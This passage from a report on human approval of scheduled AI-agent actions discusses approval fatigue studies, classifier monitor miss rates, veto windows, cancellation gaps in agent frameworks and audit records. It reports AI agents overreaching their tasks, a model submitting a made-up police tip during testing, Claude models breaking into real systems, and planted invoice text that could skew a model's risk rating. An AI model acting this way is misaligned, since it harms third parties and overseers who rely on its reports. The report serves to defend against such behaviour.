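Two smaller studies found people more alert. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these seven. Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. For instance, nobody had asked the assistant to call the airport and confirm the flight, but 88% allowed it, perhaps because they found it helpful.

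In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 agent requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file, without mentioning that it built the file from raw invoice rows. With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

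| Study and display | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests refused | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.7% | About 8 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Half | 45.0% | 16.3 seconds |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | Half | 75.8% | 33.2 seconds |

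The participants, tasks and displays all differed, so the table can't show why the results differed. But people did worst where bad requests were rarest, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger there. If a payment agent goes wrong once in several hundred runs, its approvers may score closer to 13.6% than 75.8%, although they would have more at stake than paid testers.

Asking approvers how confident they feel will not reveal whether they have missed a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed, but they often missed the defect and remained highly confident when the checks passed. A request to pay the wrong account resembles a defect that passes the checks, because nothing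 on the screen has failed.

### Reviewing hours later

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 programmers through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had proposed on GitHub. The programmers reviewed the changes after a delay, and the median delay grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours between the first and second half of each programmer's reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% over the same span, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews.

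The correlation between delay and approval was only 0.08, which could be chance, so it is weak evidence that the delay made reviewers careless. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing backlog fit the pattern best, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify more approvals. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general.

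Somebody returning to an agent's run has to reconstruct what happened, while a code reviewer can still read the whole change 13 hours later. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. Many wanted to leave it running and come back later, but one said that after missing the moment, "it's hard for me to go back". In a later test with 12 people, a new display helped them find errors faster but did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error.

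Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that the longer an instruction to cockpit automation takes to have an effect, the less likely anyone is to notice an error in it. Memory fades, and on long flights a relief crew may be monitoring the results of someone else's input. The manager is in a similar position on Friday, judging the result of an instruction someone else gave on Monday.

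Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots notice conflicts in the actions automation proposes before consenting to them. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descent scenarios in which the proposed actions conflicted with what the pilots or air traffic control wanted. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

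These results apply only partly to the invoice. Time pressure is less of a concern because the manager has all morning to decide, while pilots have minutes. But the manager has little training in what the agent can do, whereas pilots train for this work. The finding about unexpected extras seems more relevant, because a manager who expects a supplier payment will probably check the payee and amount, and could miss that the agent would also change the supplier's record.

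### How the classifier compares

Anthropic's alternative, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the testers' sessions, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. A person who read each request carefully would presumably catch more of the commands the classifier missed.

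In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic measured both kinds of error:

- The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.
- It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.
- It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, or one in 250.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but accepted an approval that didn't cover the action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. This weakness is worrying for scheduled runs, which nearly always have an old instruction that looks like permission. Anthropic reports no test with outdated approvals.

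Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users mostly choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may do different work.

### Eighty requests in a morning

Suppose a company runs 40 tasks every night and each run holds two calls for approval. The manager arrives to find 80 requests. At Yan's eight seconds each, reviewing them takes under 11 minutes. At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, it takes about 22 minutes with an ordinary prompt and 44 with the fullest display. The last 30 requests come after the point where Anthropic's testers were catching about 5%.

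If two of the 80 are wrong, the manager would approve 1.7 of them on average at the testers' overall rate, 1.1 at the rate for Hossain's ordinary prompt and 0.5 at the rate for the fullest display. With that display, participants also refused 14.2% of the good requests, which would mean refusing about 11 of the other 78. A manager in a real office would probably refuse fewer, because half the requests the participants saw were bad, which gave them reason to be suspicious.

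Risk tiers would reduce the number of requests a person has to review. Suppose one of the two held calls in each run is a harmless look-up, like listing the company's accounts. Letting look-ups through without review leaves 40 requests. If 30 of those are small payments that match an exact permission, they can go through too. The reviewer then has the same 44 minutes for only ten requests, or more than four minutes each, which is long enough to phone a supplier.

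Irreversible actions may be rare enough to make human review of them practical. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model rated nearly a million tool calls from the company's customers, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo more actions than in accounts payable.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read data freely, having one person approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. This is vendor guidance with no measurements to support it. AWS's other guide lets medium-risk actions proceed with a notification, so the two guides differ on which actions need approval. AWS sensibly recommends using fixed rules to assign the risk tier, because text planted in an invoice could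 lead a language model to rate a payment as low-risk.

Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. Some of Yan's participants first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions in those prompts, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had put off most decisions. The comparison is imperfect, because Yan recruited extra people for this group alone and its members saw only the actions their own rules sent to them. Still, a company that introduces tiers should measure whether its approvers use the time they gain to review the remaining actions more carefully.

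Batching is another option. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that group related actions into one decision or ask a person to approve a whole plan. One request per run would reduce 80 decisions to 40. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its permission prompts, which suggests that they engage more with plans, although they may reject a plan just because they want the work done another way. The manager should also be able to approve or reject each payment in a batch, or a bad payment could go through with nine good ones.

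### Approval or a veto window

Instead of waiting for approval, the software could use a veto window, announcing the payment and making it at noon unless the manager objects. On the ten-level scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, the computer acts at level five if a person approves, and at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.

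The difference lies in what happens when nobody looks. Let *r* be the chance that the manager reviews a request in time, and *c* the chance of catching a bad one during that review. A bad payment then goes through with probability

- *r*(1 − *c*) if it needs approval
- 1 − *rc* if it has a veto window.

The share of bad payments that go through is always higher with a veto window than with required approval. The difference is 1 − *r*, where *r* is the share of requests the manager reviews in time. If the manager reviews 90% of requests in time and catches 75.8% of the bad ones among them, about 22% of bad payments go through with required approval and 32% with a veto window. The share of good payments that go through also rises by ten percentage points, because they no longer depend on the manager answering.

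A veto window is therefore worthwhile if

*pL* < (1 − *p*)*D*

where *p* is the share of payments that are bad, *L* is the loss from a bad one, and *D* is the cost of failing to make a good one on time. If one payment in 100 is bad and loses 4,000 euros, *pL* is 40 euros. If a late payment costs 20 euros, the other side is 19.80 euros, and the company should require approval. For restarting a test server, *L* may be close to zero, and a veto window makes more sense.

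This calculation assumes that people review equally carefully under both methods, which nobody seems to have tested with AI agents. Veto windows may do worse, since they rely on people to notice a problem and step in. Olson's review found that people are poor monitors and tend to check only whether a system is doing what they expect.

Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. A user who schedules a run for 02:00 can give the agent the same freedom but will not be there to interrupt it.

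A window from 02:03 to 03:00 would offer almost no protection because *r* would be close to zero. The invoice's window would have to include working hours, and the software would still need to re-check the facts before paying.

### What the approver needs to see

An approval request for the invoice could contain the following:

| Information | What the manager sees at 08:30 |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Pay 4,000 euros to this supplier, at this account number |
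| The original permission | The user's terms from Monday, word for word |
| What has changed since | The company's limit fell to 3,000 euros on Wednesday, and the supplier's account number changed at 07:00 today |
| When the agent read the facts | 02:03, from version 7 of the bank record, which is now at version 8 |
| The consequence | The money goes to the old account, and the company may not be able to recover it |
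| The cost of waiting | The invoice is due today, and the permission ends at 18:00 |

Hossain and colleagues tested several of these items. Showing the exact details of the action reduced approvals of unsafe requests from 55.0% to 43.3%. Adding the user's original restriction and a full log of the run reduced them to 32.5%. A fourth display contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Participants approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with this display.

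The last improvement is uncertain. After adjustment, the linked display could be anywhere from 19.7 points better than the log to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on several intermediate steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the linked display. Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps to show reviewers when the agent read the facts or what waiting costs, though the invoice example shows why a manager would want this information.

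The consequence shown to the reviewer has to come from recorded events, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Even then, the monitor behind the linked display missed 13 of 120 staged violations, so a request without a warning could still be unsafe.

Many existing prompts show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone.

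### Checking that approval works

A company can test its approvers the way Anthropic's vendor did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends sending reviewers wrong proposals, blocking those proposals before they take effect, and recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request. If people approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states. For the invoice system, the company could learn more from an occasional test request with an altered account number than from the approval rate.

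A long run of approvals is also a poor reason to remove the approval step, which Microsoft suggests doing for actions a user always approves. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Before removing the step, a company should check that the approver would have refused a bad request. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking the work of anyone with a long streak of approvals.

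Some companies may also have a legal duty to oversee their agents. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "effective oversight" of high-risk AI systems. The paper also describes human approval of every autonomous action as impossible. A company has to check the current regulation to find out whether its agent counts as high-risk and when the duty takes effect. If the duty applies, a record of test requests that approvers caught would probably be better evidence of effective oversight than a log showing that they approved 97% of all requests.

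## Late runs, cancellation and review afterwards

In the invoice example, the run started on time, and nobody tried to stop it. Suppose instead that the scheduler's server crashes at 01:50 on Friday and comes back at 02:30. The user's permission and the company's limit still apply, but the run is half an hour late. The scheduler has to start it, skip it or ask somebody.

### Starting late

Many schedulers handle this with a grace period. *Scheduling Tasks (Experimental)*, in the manual for Solace, a platform where companies run agents, gives a default of ten minutes. Solace still starts a run that is less than ten minutes late. After that, it skips the run and records in the history how late it was. Trinity, another agent platform, allows an hour, according to its guide *Scheduling*. At 02:30, Trinity would start the invoice run and Solace would skip it.

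The owner might not notice the skipped payment until somebody reads the history. Solace says it notifies the owner when a run completes, fails or times out, but does not mention notifying them about skipped runs.

If a task misses several start times, both platforms run it once to catch up. That suits a task that looks for new work, but not one that pays a fixed sum on each run.

A company can choose what to do with a late run as follows:

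- Run it if the work doesn't depend on the hour and enough time remains for any approval.
- Skip it if the next run will cover the same work.
- Ask the owner again if the delay may have changed what they want, or if the permission is about to end.

The agent could reasonably start the invoice run at 02:30 or even at 11:00. At 17:50 it should ask a manager, because the permission ends at 18:00 and the manager is unlikely to answer within ten minutes.

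According to Anthropic, a scheduled Claude Code task that loses its GitHub connection resumes on its own if the owner reconnects within 72 hours. After that, the owner also has to turn the task back on. A connection lost on Friday evening and restored on Monday morning is within the limit, so nobody has to confirm that the task is still wanted. That seems fine for tidying code, but for payments a company should probably ask for confirmation after any loss of access, since somebody may have cut it off on purpose.

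Trinity also lets developers add a small program that runs before each scheduled run and can cancel it. The program is meant to avoid paying for runs with nothing to do, and it is poorly suited to checking permission. If it crashes or takes more than 60 seconds, the run starts anyway, whereas a permission check should stop the run in those cases. The "Run now" button also bypasses the program.

### Overlaps and retries

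Solace runs only one execution of a task at a time and skips a start that comes too early. It doesn't limit runs across different tasks, so two tasks could still pay the same invoice. To prevent held runs from piling up, it takes the unusual approach of immediately failing any scheduled run that stops to ask for approval, and it pauses the task after ten failures in a row. A scheduled run could therefore never pay an invoice above the limit.

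Retries are riskier than overlaps because the first attempt may have done more than the scheduler recorded. If the connection drops just after the bank accepts a payment, the invoice stays marked as unpaid and the retry pays it again.

In Trinity, schedules that people create have no retries by default, but those created through its tool for agents get one. Before retrying a timed run, Trinity checks whether the owner has since switched off the agent's scheduled work. If so, it drops the retry without writing a record. It skips this check for runs started by hand.

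Resuming after an approval can also repeat an action. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks with small programs that use no language model and log when each action happens. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for multi-step work, restarts a step from the beginning when a person approves. If the step pays a deposit and then asks for approval to pay the balance, approving the balance pays the deposit twice. Both the Python and JavaScript versions repeated actions in this way. Three of the other frameworks record completed work and did not repeat it.

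The remedy is to give each effect a single-use identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key. The service that makes the payment refuses any identifier it has already used. The identifier has to stay the same across retries and differ between payments, so it matters what the company builds it from:

| Identifier | What happens on a retry | Weakness for the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| A new random number for each attempt | The payment goes through again | It gives no protection |
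| A fingerprint of the payment details | The service refuses the repeat | A payment to the new bank account counts as a different payment |
| The supplier and invoice number | The service refuses the repeat | An invoice paid in instalments needs an instalment number too |

The last one is best here, because the company owes the money once, whichever account it goes to.

### Four ways to stop

At 09:00 the user phones the supplier and learns that the new account number came from a fraudster. The user now wants to stop everything, and has four controls that do different things:

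| Control | What it stops | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the schedule | Future starts | A run already in progress |
| Cancel the run | The agent's next steps | A tool call already under way, and the next scheduled run |
| Refuse the held payment | That payment | The rest of the run, and later runs that request the payment again |
| Revoke the permission | Later actions that the software checks against it | The run itself, and payments already released |

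Pausing is the easiest action to misunderstand. When a task's owner pauses it in Solace, a run in progress continues, but a retry waiting to start won't run. Someone who pauses the invoice task at 02:02 could still see a payment at 02:03.

A user who suspects fraud should revoke the permission first, because that stops every run and retry if the payment software checks permission when it commits a payment. They can then refuse the held payment, cancel the run and pause the schedule. None of these steps recovers money that has already left the account, so somebody also has to call the bank.

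The person who notices the problem may not be allowed to stop it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the example of an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. Scheduled tasks can leave people in a milder version of this situation. A Claude Code task belongs to one person's account and is not shared with colleagues. An organisation owner can turn off scheduled tasks, but only for everyone at once. In Trinity, only the agent's owner or an administrator can disable a schedule. The company should make sure someone with permission to stop the invoice task is reachable on Friday morning.

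### When a stop comes too late

Even the right control may not stop an action in time. Khan found these gaps:

| What the user did | What still happened | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Left a run waiting for approval | Another action from the same step took effect | All five frameworks that ask before acting |
| Cancelled a run | A tool finished its work after the framework had reported the cancellation | All six, for some kinds of tool |
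| Set a time limit | A tool finished its work after the framework had reported the timeout | Both editions of LangGraph, and Microsoft Agent Framework |

The sixth framework, CrewAI, requests human feedback only after the tool has run. It also reported a timeout only after the overdue work had finished.

Whether a cancellation worked often depended on how the tool or task was implemented, which the user can't see. Three of the Python frameworks stopped a tool written as asynchronous code but not the same tool running in a separate thread. Similarly, a cancelled Temporal task stopped only if it regularly reported back to the server; otherwise it finished its work.

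The approval gap matters most because a second action can run in the same step that pauses the first, before any reviewer can respond. If an agent requests the invoice payment and emails the supplier in one step, pausing the payment may not stop the email. Khan treats this as a mismatch between what the control's name suggests and what it does, and leaves open whether each case is a bug.

Khan tested whether real models trigger the gap by running four of them in LangGraph on three tasks chosen to provoke it. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate ranged from zero for DeepSeek to 44% for GPT-4o, though these are older models. On ordinary customer-service tasks, models mostly acted one step at a time, and none of 71 batches combined an action needing approval with a harmless look-up. Khan also collected 13 public reports of related faults, but none described an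 action going ahead during an approval. The gap is real but probably uncommon in everyday work.

A stop can also leave a misleading record. In a test for *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), researchers interrupted a 30-second command in software they had built to run an agent's tools. The software immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but in all three attempts the command ran to the end and the program then exited with the code for success. The paper also lists cases a developer should test for, such as an approval request that stays on the screen after the stop, so that clicking "Allow" still runs a step.

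### Khan's repair

Khan's fix is a separate program called SoundGate, which every tool must call just before it acts. SoundGate holds an action until a person decides, keeps blocking an action that a person has rejected, and blocks requests that reuse an identifier. Once somebody cancels a run, it blocks all further actions from that run. A tool may keep computing after the cancellation, but it can't make the payment.

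With SoundGate, no action went ahead during the pause in the same 1,200 runs. It also blocked the late and repeated effects in all six frameworks. In 20 customer-service episodes, it allowed all 20 legitimate changes and added about a millisecond to each.

The protection covers only tools that developers connect to it, although Khan also showed that the operating system can block network access for other tools. It cannot recall a payment already on its way to the bank. It also does not check whether the facts behind an approval are still current, so the company would still need the check that caught the changed bank record at 08:31.

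SoundGate also stores identifiers separately for each run. Trinity gives every retry a new execution record, linked to the first. If the company identified the run by the new record's number, SoundGate would treat the retry as a new run and allow a second payment. All attempts should therefore use the first record's number.

### What the run list leaves out

In Claude Code's run history, "Cancelled" can be as misleading as "Succeeded". Archiving a successful run's session changes the run's label to "Cancelled", so a user tidying the list could make a completed payment look as if it never happened.

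Trinity offers a second run that audits the first. It reads the task and the agent's answer, looks for the claimed results, and returns a verdict of pass, fail or partial. The audit is off by default and does not cover runs that gave no answer. It could discover that the agent never paid the invoice, but would not discover that the agent paid without approval, because by default it has no information about approvals.

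To answer that question later, the company needs a record like this:

| What to record | For the 08:31 refusal |
|---|---|
| Times | Due at 02:00, facts read and request sent at 02:03, approved at 08:30, checked at 08:31 |
| Policy version | The rules as changed on Wednesday, with a limit of 3,000 euros |
| Approval | The manager's name, and the payment and bank record (version 7) shown on the screen |
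| Action | Payee, account, sum and single-use identifier |
| Agent | The model, instructions and tools, and the number of the attempt |
| Outcome | Refused because the bank record had reached version 8 |

The software has to save the version of the policy that applied at the time of the decision, because a reviewer who looks up the limit in December will find December's limit, which may be different. The record of each completed payment should include the bank's reference so that an accountant can match it to the bank statement. A payment on the statement without a matching record has bypassed the checks.

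The company also has to keep these records long enough. By default, Solace keeps the latest 100 executions of each task, which covers about two days for a task that runs every half hour.

### Eighty-one days

A 2026 case that did not involve scheduling shows how long an unwanted action can go unnoticed. Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip through the page's form.

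Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

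The evidence was in the logs throughout, so better record-keeping alone would not have helped. The instructions forbade purchases, new accounts and anything destructive, but not submitting forms, so a search for broken rules could easily have missed the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The company has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

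A search can also miss an incident because it leaves out the relevant logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. Anthropic found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, when it was gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator and came across a set the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

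Few companies could review logs on that scale, but a company with 40 nightly tasks can list every lasting effect from the night before and have somebody read the list each morning. The list should come from the bank, the mail server and other affected systems, because an agent's own report may leave some effects out.

### Four tests for a new schedule

Before a new schedule handles real money, the company can try it on a test copy of its payment system. The tester sets the task to run in a few minutes and interferes in four ways:

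| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rule | Schedules a 4,000-euro payment, then lowers the limit to 3,000 euros before the run | The run starts but holds the payment, and the request gives the new limit as the reason |
| Revoke the owner | Removes the owner's right to make payments while the request is waiting, then has a manager approve it | The software refuses the payment, and no retry or later run can make it |
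| Delay the answer | Leaves the request unanswered until it expires, then clicks "approve" | The software pays nothing, frees any reserved money and tells the approver that the request has expired |
| Cancel mid-run | Makes the payment tool wait 30 seconds before paying, and cancels the run during the wait | No payment appears after the software confirms the cancellation, and the schedule's next run date is unchanged |

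The tester should check the test bank's ledger as well as the run list. In the last test, they need to check the ledger again after a minute, because a tool that ignores the cancellation will pay after the screen shows "cancelled". Khan's results apply to particular versions of each framework, so the company should repeat the tests after every upgrade.
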